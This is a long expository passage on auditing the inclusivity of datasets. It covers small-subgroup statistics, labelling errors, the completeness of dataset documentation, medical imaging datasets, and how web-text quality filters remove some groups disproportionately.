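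Dividing the hospital's three patient groups by two sexes and four age bands gives 24 intersectional subgroups. Group C's 40 test patients would fall into eight of them, with an average of five each. If the model's true accuracy were 90% for everyone, a subgroup of five would score 60% or less about 8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of eight such subgroups would do so is about 49%. An auditor who reported the worst-scoring subgroup would therefore often be reporting a difference due to chance.

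Statistical tests can also produce false positives when auditors make many comparisons. Auditors usually call a gap *significant* if groups that do not really differ would show a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. Across 24 independent comparisons with no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is about 71%.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each comparison. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 24 comparisons, the interval for C's overall accuracy would widen from 77–96% to 67–98%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the gaps an auditor flags. Either correction makes real failures in small groups harder to detect, so an auditor should choose the most important comparisons before seeing the results and treat the rest as leads to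 check on new data.

### What significance tracks

Auditors sometimes rank problems by whether the gaps are significant. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested this practice on artificial health records with disparities they had built in. They simulated 16 diseases and 15 attributes, such as income, race and housing, and trained models to predict each disease. They defined the gap for an attribute as the largest difference between any two of its groups in sensitivity or in false positive rate.

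For each attribute they also calculated a *minimum detectable effect*, roughly the smallest gap that a test would have an 80% chance of finding:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √( 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n )

Here n is the number of people with the disease in the attribute's smallest group, and 0.3 is an assumed rate. The table shows averages over the 16 diseases. Gaps are given as fractions, so 0.27 means 27 percentage points.

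| Attribute | Gap | Sick people in smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area deprivation | 0.54 | 7 | 0.67 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 0.70 | 3 | 1.02 | Not tested |

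Race had a larger gap than food security but reached significance for fewer diseases, because one racial group had only about nine sick people. Across the 15 attributes, the rank correlation between gap size and the number of diseases with a significant result was 0.56. When Roy and colleagues divided each gap by its minimum detectable effect, the correlation rose to 0.78. Significance therefore depended heavily on the size of the smallest group as well as the size of the gap.

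The models showed no significant age gap for any disease, but this doesn't establish that they treated all ages equally, because the data were insufficient to reliably detect a gap smaller than 33 points. Combining race and insurance produced the largest gap, but the smallest group had about three sick people, and the minimum detectable effect was above 1, which is larger than any possible gap. Roy and colleagues had not planned to test such combinations and make no claims about them.

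The minimum detectable effect is only a rough guide. The gap for area deprivation was significant for every disease even though it was smaller than this minimum, perhaps because larger groups also differed. The correlations come from only 15 attributes in one artificial population. They still support reporting the size of the smallest group and the minimum detectable effect next to every gap, which takes little effort.

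For the hospital, 24 sick test patients from C give a minimum detectable effect of 37 points. The formula assumes both groups are that small. Allowing for A's 320 sick patients reduces the figure to about 27 points. The test set would probably reveal the 45-point gap in false negative rates from the earlier example, but it would probably miss a 15-point gap, which would still be serious for patients.

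### Where group labels come from

All these calculations assume correct group labels, and auditors get labels from four main sources.

- *Self-report.* People describe themselves. This is usually the best source for identity, but some people decline to answer, and those who decline may differ from the rest.
- *Annotators.* Other people guess from a photograph, a voice or a name. They can guess only what is visible or audible, and they may disagree.
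- *Classifiers.* A model guesses, usually after training on annotators' guesses, so it can inherit their mistakes and add its own.
- *Proxies.* The auditor relies on an associated variable, such as a postcode or type of insurance.

In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) found limits in both annotators and classifiers. Three people who were not skin specialists labelled face images on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. They rarely agreed fully on whether a face was type III or type IV, so the researchers merged the two types. By the paper's figures, these types cover roughly half of the world's population, so the merged category could hide large differences.

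They then trained a neural network on some of these labels. It chose the right skin type for 76% of one set of images and no more than 65% of another. An existing model guessed gender much better, agreeing with the annotators on 94% to 97% of images, though both the model and the annotators had only two options.

A badly chosen proxy can fail without warning. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic that checks whether a model relies on variables associated with a disadvantaged group. With the right variables, it correctly identified the cause of the disparity in all 144 controlled cases. When given unrelated variables in 48 cases where the model was at fault, it reported no material disparity in 36 and attributed the disparity to faulty labels in the other 12. Auditors should therefore name and justify their proxies before running the check, because a faulty model tested with the wrong proxies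 can produce the same output as a sound one.

### How classifier errors can hide a shortage

Suppose the hospital had no record of its patients' groups and used a classifier to guess them from names. The classifier recognises 90% of C's members and wrongly assigns 10% of everyone else to C. Among the 10,000 records, it would label as C:

- 180 of the 200 people who belong to C
- 980 of the 9,800 people who do not

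The measured share is 1,160 of 10,000, or 11.6%, although the true share is 2%. Because C makes up 10% of the region, the ratio of its share to the reference distribution would appear to be 1.16 instead of 0.20. An audit would report that the hospital's scarcest group was slightly overrepresented.

The error would also distort a test of the model, because only 16% of the people labelled C would be in that group. If the model were right for 70% of C and about 94% of the others, and its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, its measured accuracy for people labelled C would be about 90%. The test would show a gap of about 4 points instead of about 24.

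When a classifier assigns group labels, its errors distort estimates for small groups the most. Nearly everyone is outside a small group, so even if the classifier wrongly includes only a small share of them, the false members can outnumber the true ones. The same classifier would distort the estimate much less for a group that made up half of the data.

An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can work backwards. If s is the fraction of the group that the classifier recognises and f is the fraction of other people it wrongly includes:

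true share = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

For C, this gives (0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02, which is correct. But the estimate is very sensitive to f. If the hospital believed f was 9%, it would estimate C's share at 3.2%, and if it believed f was 11%, at 0.8%. Measuring f to within one percentage point would take about 3,500 people the hospital already knew were outside C.

### A test that allows for labelling errors

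Lafargue and colleagues designed a statistical test for datasets that a classifier has labelled. Before comparing a dataset with a reference distribution, they estimate the classifier's accuracy on images with human labels. If the accuracy is 76%, they pick 24% of the machine-made labels at random and replace them with random draws from the reference distribution. They run the test, repeat the process many times and take the median result. The replacement pulls the dataset towards the reference, so a difference has to be larger to be detected.

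The method was tried on 10,000 computer-generated faces and a sample of 1,500 celebrity photographs, all fully labelled by annotators. In 135 comparisons with reference shares, the result was "no difference" 20 times with the correction and six times without it. In comparisons of the ages and skin types of men and women, the correction changed 88 of 126 results, making 84 of them more tolerant.

Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between men and women leans towards finding no difference. They accept this because too many false alarms might discourage people from using the tool. This choice is questionable for an inclusivity audit, where a missed shortage may do more harm than an unnecessary check.

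The method also cannot detect a shortage masked by the classifier's labels. In the hospital example, the auditor would replace 10% of the labels with draws from the census shares, and C's measured share would move from 11.6% to 11.4%. The correction narrows the measured gap but does not recover the true share of 2%.

### Auditing from a small labelled sample

*Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples* (Keswani and Celis, 2021) describes a way to audit a dataset without labelling it. The auditor uses a *control set* of about 50 labelled examples, half from each of two groups. Embeddings from a pre-trained neural network are used to measure how similar each image in the dataset is to each half of the control set. The more the dataset resembles one half, the larger the estimated share of that group.

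As a simplified example, suppose the average similarity is 1.6 between two people from the same group and 1.2 between two people from different groups. If a dataset's average similarity to group C's half of the control set is 1.24, that is a tenth of the way from 1.2 to 1.6, so C's estimated share of the dataset is 10%.

The method requires the control examples to be typical of their groups as they appear in the dataset, so portraits make a poor control set for full-length photographs. The similarity measure must also separate the groups, at least on average. Keswani and Celis proved that if both conditions hold, the control set can be very small, because its required size grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

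The method was tested on PPB, the parliamentary portraits from Gender Shades, using collections of 500 images with known mixes. Its estimates of the gender balance were close to the truth. Its estimates for skin tone were right on average but varied widely from one control set to the next. Average similarity within groups exceeded similarity between groups by 0.35 for gender but only 0.08 for skin tone. Choosing the most distinctive labelled examples for the control set made the results steadier but introduced some bias.

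For a small group the differences are smaller still. In the simplified example, a dataset in which C had a 2% share would score 1.208 instead of 1.24, and a slightly unrepresentative control set could easily produce an error of that size. The method also gives an estimate for the whole dataset without identifying which records belong to which group, so it cannot help measure performance for each group.

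Its main advantage is that an auditor can reuse one control set for many collections, such as image search results for hundreds of occupations. For a single dataset, labelling a random sample by hand is often better. If the hospital asked 50 randomly chosen patients to state their group and one belonged to C, the Wilson interval for C's share would be 0.4% to 10.5%, which is too wide to be useful. If it asked 400 and eight belonged to C, the interval would be 1% to 4%, which would be clear evidence of a shortage. Those 400 answers would be about as informative as the name classifier with its 3,500 checked labels.

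### Groups that nobody listed

An audit can also miss a group that a model fails on, because nobody thought to define that group. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, looked for such groups by combining people's attributes with the conditions in which they were photographed. They trained two kinds of model to guess gender from faces, then grouped the test images by race, age, brightness, image quality and accessories such as glasses. Where a dataset had no labels for brightness or quality, they calculated these values from the images.

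One model was 92.34% accurate on the UTKFace test images. Its accuracy fell to 86.59% on the brightest images, its worst result for any single visual condition, and to 65.91% for the worst combination of personal and visual attributes. The equivalent gap between overall and worst-group accuracy was 21 to 22 points on FairFace and about 8 on a set of celebrity photographs.

Aslam and colleagues left out combinations below a minimum size, but the remaining ones could still be small. A score of 65.91% matches 29 right answers out of 44, or the same proportion of a multiple of 44. With 44 images, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 51% to 78%. The failure is almost certainly real, because a group with a true accuracy of 92% would score that low less than once in a million tries. Its size is harder to judge, because the worst-scoring of many small groups probably also had some bad luck.

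Score changes after a repair need the same caution. After one attempt to improve the model, its worst group score on UTKFace rose from 65.91% to 72.73%, while overall accuracy fell by almost three points. In a group of 44, that rise would be three more correct answers. Another attempt raised the worst score to 74.19%, which is impossible for a group of 44, so by then the lowest score probably belonged to a different group. Aslam and colleagues rightly recommend repeating the audit after every repair, but an auditor should track each group separately, preferably on new images, and not just the lowest score.

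This kind of search covers only combinations of attributes that somebody recorded or could calculate. It would not find a group defined by a clinic, dialect or medical history that the data do not include.

### When the data cannot support a claim

An auditor should sometimes decline to judge. *OpenBrain* (2026) describes a collection of 35,838 brain scans from 607 public datasets, with the regions of each brain marked by software. Seven automatic checks, rather than a manual review of every scan, give each scan a risk score. The quarter with the lowest risk form a "high confidence" tier, and the quarter with the highest are flagged.

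Women supply 52.0% of the high-confidence scans but 35.0% of the flagged ones, while men supply 23.6% and 38.8%. The people in the flagged scans are also older on average. The software could be less reliable for men and older people, so these differences may not support conclusions about the people themselves.

The researchers make no such claim. Sex is recorded for 72.9% of the scans, age for 63.8% and health status for 29.0%, and they consider race recorded too rarely to support any statement about errors by group. The flagged and high-confidence tiers also differ in equipment. Philips and GE scanners produced 31.1% of the flagged scans but only 10.1% of the high-confidence ones, and scans from older, weaker machines were also more common among those flagged. If more of the men had been scanned on such machines, the gap could come from the equipment. The researchers present these differences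 as evidence about the reliability of the labels, and explicitly not about fairness.

The figures still show who remains after filtering. Among scans with a recorded sex, women make up about 55% of the full collection and 69% of the high-confidence tier. A developer who kept only the high-confidence scans would change the mix of people considerably, whatever the reason for the difference in scores.

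## Is documentation completed, and what does it predict?

Documentation helps an auditor only if dataset makers write it, and many write very little. Even complete documentation might not change what engineers do or help anyone predict how a model will perform.

### Which parts makers write

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, gives uploaders a template for a *dataset card*, a page that describes the data. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 7,433 (30.9%) had a card with any content, and another 6,578 had an empty card file. But the datasets with cards accounted for 95.0% of all downloads, so a developer who picks a popular dataset will usually find some documentation.

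Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text in all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Makers may write more when their datasets are popular, or good cards may attract users. These figures don't show which explanation is right.

The dataset card section that matters most for inclusivity covers social impact, biases and other limitations. It made up 2.1% of the text on the cards of the 100 most popular datasets, while the general description made up 36.2%. Makers who wrote this section averaged about 98 words, and some included information auditors need, such as a warning that women were fewer than half of the speakers in most of the dataset's languages. Yang and colleagues' software only checked for section titles with text beneath them, so a card with one vague sentence per section would count as complete.

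Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, took 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories and checked whether the download page answered 39 questions, most of them from datasheets. The work first appeared in 2023, so it describes roughly the same period. Very few pages answered more than half of the questions. The table shows how often pages answered some of them. Rows with an asterisk cover only the 38 datasets about people.

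| Information | Datasets that include it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| What a record contains | 92% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| How the makers collected the data | 53% |
| Missing values | 50% |
| How the makers sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When the makers collected the data | 19% |
| Whether a user could identify individuals or subpopulations* | 15% |
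| Whether people consented* | 5% |
| Offensive content or biases | 3% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Possible effects on the people in the data | 0% |

Most of what an inclusivity audit needs is in the lower half of the table. The answers also varied widely between repositories. All the OpenML pages and 88% of the UCI pages had information on missing values, compared with 12% on Kaggle and none on Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences largely to the repositories' page layouts, because dataset makers tend to supply the information a page has a place for. A repository could therefore probably get many more makers to publish group counts by adding a field for them.

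Rondina and colleagues read only the pages where people download the data, and some makers may have described consent in a research paper instead. For *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) read papers, datasheets and websites for 114 datasets that include human voices, looking for answers to 143 questions, such as whether people had consented. They grouped the questions into categories, including one on consent with nine questions, and counted a category as covered if the documentation answered at least one of its questions.

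Even on this generous test, ownership and licensing was the only ethical category that more than half of the datasets covered. Makers who recruited speakers directly wrote the most, and more than half of them mentioned something about the representation of groups. Those who scraped recordings from the web wrote almost nothing on any ethical category except ownership. Scraping also supplied most of the datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings, so the largest datasets tend to have the least documentation about people. Hutiri and colleagues add that a "yes" means only that the makers mentioned a subject. Someone still has to judge whether, for instance, the consent was voluntary.

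More recent cards have the same weakness. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *AdaQE-CG*, collected 6,481 Hugging Face dataset cards in August 2025, choosing only datasets with a research paper. An AI model sorted the text of each card into 12 fields and rated its confidence in what it found. The researchers then calculated an average:

completeness = sum of the field scores / number of fields

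An empty field scores 0, a field that doesn't apply scores 1, and any other field scores between 0.25 and 1 depending on the model's confidence. Technical fields, such as the structure of the data, contributed most of the total score. Fields on privacy, legal and ethical matters, and limitations contributed much less for every kind of data.

The index correlated weakly with downloads, at 0.26. Its strongest association was with labels from crowdworkers, at −0.38, so cards tended to be less complete for the datasets where a reader has most reason to ask who chose the labels. The index also weights every field equally. If the hospital wrote 11 perfect fields and left the one on bias and fairness blank, it would score 0.92.

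Some of these gaps remain even when several sources are combined. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI models to assemble a card for each dataset from its paper, its Hugging Face page and its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Between 8% and 20% of the fields remained empty, depending on which model did the final editing. The range suggests that some of the gap depends on a model's threshold for counting a passage as an answer.

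### Medical datasets

Researchers need patients' attributes to test medical models on each group, yet many public datasets lack them. In *Demographic Reporting in Publicly Available Chest Radiograph Data Sets*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed 23 collections of chest X-rays that were public in February 2021 and found that only two reported race or ethnicity. In *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive*, Dulaney and Virostko (2024) compared patients in a large public archive with Americans who have cancer. They could include only 83 of the archive's 189 studies, those of human cancer with demographic data.

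*Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets* (Galanty, Luitse and colleagues, 2024) applied the 45-item BEAMRAD checklist to 37 datasets published between 2019 and mid-2023. The datasets contained MRI scans, retinal photographs or recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

| Information | Datasets that include it |
|---|---|
| Where the makers collected the data | 34 of 37 |
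| Patient attributes, such as age and sex | 59% |
| When the makers collected the data | 17 of 37 |
| Limitations of the dataset | 7 of 37 |
| Missing data | 5 of 37 |

The makers of only one dataset named a lack of diversity as a limitation. Medical image datasets have had formal reporting guidelines since 2018, while heart recording datasets have none of their own. Galanty and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the makers of the two kinds of dataset documented. Voluntary guidelines may improve documentation less than a field on an upload form does.

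Reviewers also have to decide how to score missing information. In *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026), Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues rated the risk of seven kinds of bias in 22 datasets of abdominal scans, using only public documentation. They could not rate the balance of ages and sexes in six datasets, or the period of collection in eight. Each high risk added one point to a dataset's total, and each moderate or unknown risk added a third of a point. A total of at least 2 but less than 3 meant "high" bias, and 3 or more meant "critical".

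Under these rules, a dataset with no documentation would score 2.33 and count as "high", while a dataset whose makers described three serious flaws, and which was clearly sound otherwise, would score 3 and count as "critical". Danaei and colleagues had good reason not to treat an unknown as safe, but their formula can rate an undocumented dataset as less risky than a documented one. An auditor could avoid this by counting every unknown as a high risk or by reporting the number of unknowns separately.

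### Whether a datasheet changes decisions

Researchers first proposed datasheets with little evidence about how engineers would use them. Boyd's doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), started from this gap. In an experiment published in 2021, Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while solving a problem using a dataset with deliberate ethical flaws. The 11 engineers who also received a datasheet consulted it, and they raised ethical concerns earlier and more often than the 12 without one.

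Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the Docs*, cite the experiment as directly connecting datasheets with better practice. It is the best evidence for that connection, but the sample was small and the engineers knew that somebody was listening. It shows that a datasheet can help people notice a problem, not that they will reject a convenient dataset when a deadline is near. An engineer at work is also likely to find a much less detailed document, with little or nothing about bias.

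Interviews help explain why. In 2022, researchers interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, and had them answer questions from datasheets. The practitioners usually improvised their documentation to meet immediate needs. They wanted it to fit the tools they already used and be automated as much as possible. Many struggled to work out what a stranger would need to know about their data. They also failed to connect the datasheet questions with their ethical purposes.

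Reid and Williams interviewed 13 people who work with voice data or similar recordings and read the documentation of nine voice datasets. They found the documentation fragmented and too inconsistent for users to compare datasets easily. One interviewee needed to know the mix of men and women to balance the training data and test the system on each sex, but said, "Sometimes you just don't find it." Reid and Williams also cite earlier interviews in which product teams called datasets the most important place to improve fairness but had no process for collecting balanced data.

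These accounts suggest that most teams neglect documentation because it isn't part of their normal work and they rarely meet its readers. The samples are small, and 19 of the 32 people Reid and Williams approached declined. Those who agreed may care more about documentation than most of their colleagues do.

### Predicting the drop at a new hospital

Medical models usually do worse on *external validation*, a test on patients from somewhere other than where the training data came from. If documentation predicts downstream performance, readers should be able to use it to judge which models will lose the most accuracy. *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization*, a preprint from July 2026, tried to measure how well this works.

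The researchers took 100 published studies of models that read eye photographs, chest X-rays or CT scans. Each study gave the model's AUC on both the developers' own test data and external data. The median drop in AUC on external data was about 0.09. For each study, they recorded 13 facts, including training set size, model type, whether the data came from several institutions, and whether the study described the patients' age, sex or ethnicity. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the drop from these facts.

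They judged the predictions by a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (actual drop − predicted drop)² / Σ (actual drop − average drop)²

Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and guessing the average drop for every study gives about 0. The researchers divided the studies into ten parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other nine. R² was −0.34 with three facts and −0.61 with all 13. The model with all 13 therefore had squared errors 61% larger than those from guessing the average.

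The preprint has serious problems. It appears to show that the facts researchers usually report are useless for predicting the drop, but this result deserves little weight until somebody repeats the work from the original studies. The search of ten years of medical literature reportedly found exactly 100 records, all of which qualified. A search that broad should return thousands of records, most of them unsuitable. The four R² values from a check with a second model specification also match the first model's to four decimal places, which is very unlikely if the two models differ.

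Even a sound version of this analysis would not answer the main question. A strongly negative R² is a sign that the random forest learned chance patterns from too few studies, and a simpler method might have found a weak relationship. The researchers conclude that fuller reporting is needed, but had no fuller reports to test whether it would help.

The 13 facts also cover far less than a datasheet does. The one on demographics recorded only whether a study had described its patients, not who they were. Only 35 of the 100 studies had described them. The outcome was the drop in performance for all patients together, so the analysis could have missed a loss of accuracy in one group. For an inclusivity audit, the outcome to predict would be the performance gap between groups at the new hospital.

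Recorded attributes explain some of the differences between datasets. *Apples-to-Apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) compared how often each diagnosis appears in the NIH and CheXpert collections of chest X-rays. Adjusting both to the same mix of ages and sexes removed about 25% to 40% of the differences. A reader who knew only the patients' ages and sexes could therefore have anticipated part of the difference in diagnosis rates, though the study did not measure any model's accuracy.

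### What a reader can learn without a test

A reader who knows how a dataset's makers chose their patients can often see who is missing without using a model. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, a study of how models miss illness in under-served patients, includes two examples. The NIH collection comes from a research hospital that selects patients according to the illnesses it is studying. MIMIC-CXR records ethnicity and type of insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 X-rays lack both. Any comparison of ethnic groups in MIMIC-CXR therefore covers only people who were ill enough for intensive care, which a count of the missing values would not reveal.

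A reader can also rule out some uses of a dataset. For example, one of the abdominal datasets that Danaei and colleagues reviewed consists of 359 scans from a single American centre, all of patients aged 16 or under, so a developer cannot use it to support claims about adults.

Documentation can also reveal that two datasets share the same patients. Danaei and colleagues traced source descriptions and reference lists for 45 datasets and found that only 23,746 of the 47,049 scans were original. The rest came from earlier collections. A developer who trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another might be testing it on patients from the training data, which would make the score misleadingly high. For a small group, a few repeated patients could account for most of the apparent success.

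All these conclusions depend on what the makers wrote down, and inferring anything from what they left out is risky. The underdiagnosis study assumed that its collections represented the hospitals' patients, partly because the descriptions mentioned no exclusions. That assumption may have been right. But if the hospital in the invented region had omitted the line about incomplete blood tests, the same reasoning would have hidden the removal of half its group C patients.

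Somebody has to run a model to learn how much any of this matters. A reader can see that ethnicity in MIMIC-CXR is known only for intensive-care patients, but not whether a model's performance gap would be larger or smaller among the other patients. Published tests seldom answer such questions because most studies that count patients by group don't report results for each group, as Walston and colleagues found.

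### Reflection and accountability

Supporters of documentation can reply that nobody designed datasheets to predict accuracy. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset makers to think before collecting data, and Galanty and colleagues list four benefits: greater transparency and accountability, easier detection of bias, better choice of datasets, and more reflection by makers.

This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses datasheets because of the preprint's R². A developer who chooses one dataset over another is still predicting that it will work better, but that prediction can be rough. Documentation that helps a developer rule out a clearly unsuitable dataset is useful even if it can't rank the rest.

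Boyd's experiment tested people who read datasheets, so it doesn't show whether writing one makes dataset creators reflect. The interviews are discouraging on this point, because the practitioners answered the datasheet questions without seeing what they were for. A proper test would compare the data teams collect after answering the questions with the data similar teams collect without them. If datasheets work as their designers hoped, the teams that answered the questions should recruit more people from underrepresented groups.

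Accountability depends on specific statements that someone can check. The hospital stated that staff had filled in the group for 1,500 patients, so an inspector could compare this figure with the original forms and ask the hospital to explain any difference. A card with the phrase "some bias possible" gives an inspector nothing to check. Accountability also requires somebody with the power to demand an explanation, and usually nobody has that power over a volunteer who uploads a dataset to a public website.

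Automation may soon produce complete cards that serve neither purpose. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues developed AdaQE-CG to write dataset cards from research papers, and AI judges ranked its cards above those written by people. When a paper lacks the information for a field, the system adapts text from the cards of similar datasets. An AI judge found that this improved 134 of 237 dataset cards.

Borrowed text may be harmless in a field such as download instructions, but it could seriously mislead readers about the make-up of a dataset. If the hospital had left out each group's share of its data, such a system might take the figures from a neighbouring region's records, and readers would see plausible figures about the wrong people. Zhang and colleagues mark the borrowed passages in their published examples. An auditor who finds such a mark on a field about people should treat the field as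 blank and ask the dataset's makers.

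## Do these methods work for web text and human preference data?

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Developers later train it on *preference data*, people's ratings of different answers, so that it gives the kind of answer raters like. Auditors can count the people represented in preference data fairly accurately, because whoever recruited the raters could ask who they were. With web text, auditors usually have to guess who is represented, but they can still measure whose pages a developer's filters remove.

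C4, a widely studied English collection, has about 365 million documents, and some newer collections have billions. Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Very few pages list their author's age, sex or ethnicity, so auditors don't have the group shares they need to measure representation. There is also no obvious reference distribution to compare those shares with.

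People appear in web text as authors and as subjects. In a news article about nurses, the nurses are the subjects and a journalist is the author. A group can be a frequent subject but write very little of the text.

### The SoUnD framework

To make such audits more systematic, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024), in *SoUnD Framework*, organise them around who is in the data, what the content is, and how the two are associated. The researchers, who work at Google, describe roughly this procedure:

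1. Establish whether the data are for training or testing, why the team is auditing them, and what it can still change.
2. Look for signs of people, such as names or faces, and then for signs of social groups, such as pronouns, dialect or terms like "woman" and "elderly".
3. Measure the content, including topics, sexual or violent material, and where and when the text appeared.
4. Combine the two, for example by listing the topics that occur most often with each group term. All possible combinations would be too many, so the team starts with age, gender and ethnicity, and with sensitive content.
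5. Record the result and choose an action. The team can add, remove or tag data, plan a test of the finished model, publish a warning, or decide not to use the dataset.

For each analysis, the team also notes whether it counted something directly or relied on a classifier.

Díaz and colleagues tried this on C4 and found just under 50 million female pronouns and about 80 million male ones. They could not count non-binary people, because they had no reliable way to tell a singular "they" from a plural one. Terms for old age occurred only 110,000 times, often near words such as "dementia" and "degeneration", and on pages about medicine, retirement and skin care.

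A team could respond to the pronoun gap by duplicating some text and swapping the pronouns or, if it had little money, by recording the gap and testing the finished model for gender bias. The age results are harder to act on, because deleting text that contains words like "frail" might weaken a stereotype but would also remove some of the few mentions of old people. Similarly, in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images with captions, terms such as "lesbian" often appeared with pornography. Filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half the mentions of some identity terms.

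The framework has no threshold for an acceptable imbalance and no fixed list of groups. Díaz and colleagues deliberately do not link particular imbalances to particular harms, because researchers often don't know how a change in pretraining data will affect a model. The results are most useful for deciding what to test later. Counts of pronouns and group terms describe only the people a text is about, so a count of 50 million female pronouns doesn't show how many women wrote the text.

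### Who writes web pages, and where

Some web authors describe themselves on "about" pages. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected these pages from 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl and paired each with another page from the same site. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Software could assign a country to 63% of the sites, mostly the United States or the United Kingdom. The team did not try to identify race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages.

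More recent audits of image collections look for places named in captions. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that the United States, home to about 4% of the world's people, accounted for 13.6% to 21.2% of the captions that could be matched to a country in four large collections. Iceland came first in a fifth collection, perhaps because of repeated content, so an auditor should look at the captions behind a surprising figure. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) found that collections with English captions had too few images from African and South American countries, while Japan was the most common country in Japanese captions.

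Adding languages may therefore add countries, but a dataset's language is a poor guide to which countries it covers. A Portuguese-language dataset, for example, might contain nothing from Mozambique. *AtlasNLP* (2026), an audit of language datasets by country, assigns text in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Swahili to a country only with further evidence.

### Quality filters

Most developers discard much of the text they collect. Some use a classifier trained to distinguish, for example, Wikipedia articles from random web pages, and drop the pages least like Wikipedia. Others use rules about length and repetition, or remove pages that software doesn't classify as English. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, removed about 92% of the original data.

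Auditing a filter is easier than auditing a whole collection, because the unfiltered text can serve as the reference distribution. If a filter removes 10% of all pages but 30% of the pages from one group, the auditor has found a disparity without knowing the group's proper share of the web.

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters this way, most of them by removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. A filter similar to the one used for GPT-3 removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites. One of the language filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but full of product and place names, and others repeated their content in two languages. The language filters still gave Asian pages the lowest scores after the team controlled for topic and length. The team found no significant relationship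 between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

When developers filter other languages, a single quality cut-off could be too strict for some and too lenient for others. *propella-1* (2026) compared pages in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish that had passed through the same processing, and found large differences in quality and commercial content. Few languages have a quality classifier. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) describes two leading multilingual efforts, which cover 20 and 17 languages.

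### African American Language in twelve collections

Many Black Americans speak African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to look for it in 12 text collections. The share of documents the classifier identified ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which had very little filtering.

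One filter applied to C4, a list of banned words, reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, or by about 8%. It reduced the number of documents classified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, or by about 37%.

Three native speakers then checked 1,054 of the texts the classifier had selected. Even among texts where the classifier was at least 90% confident, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The dialect's true share may be even lower than the counts suggest, but the check did not measure how much of the dialect the classifier had missed, because it covered only texts the classifier had selected.

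Counting texts in the dialect also doesn't show who wrote them. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with its features in the filtered version of C4 were probably not written by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Collecting more text like this could make a model worse at representing the people who speak the dialect.

Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of pages in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen gave lower scores to the pages in African American Language. Those pages were about a third shorter on average, and Lucy and colleagues found that most filters gave higher scores to longer pages, so length may explain part of the difference.

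### Filters for harmful text

Developers also try to remove hateful or sexual text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 reports on language models and found that most developers did not release enough for others to reproduce their filters. They then ran seven filters on pages from Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. The table gives the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed. The researchers' term "post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The last column is calculated from their figures.

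| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.5% |
| List of sexual words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 21.2% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 21.4% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 24.7% |

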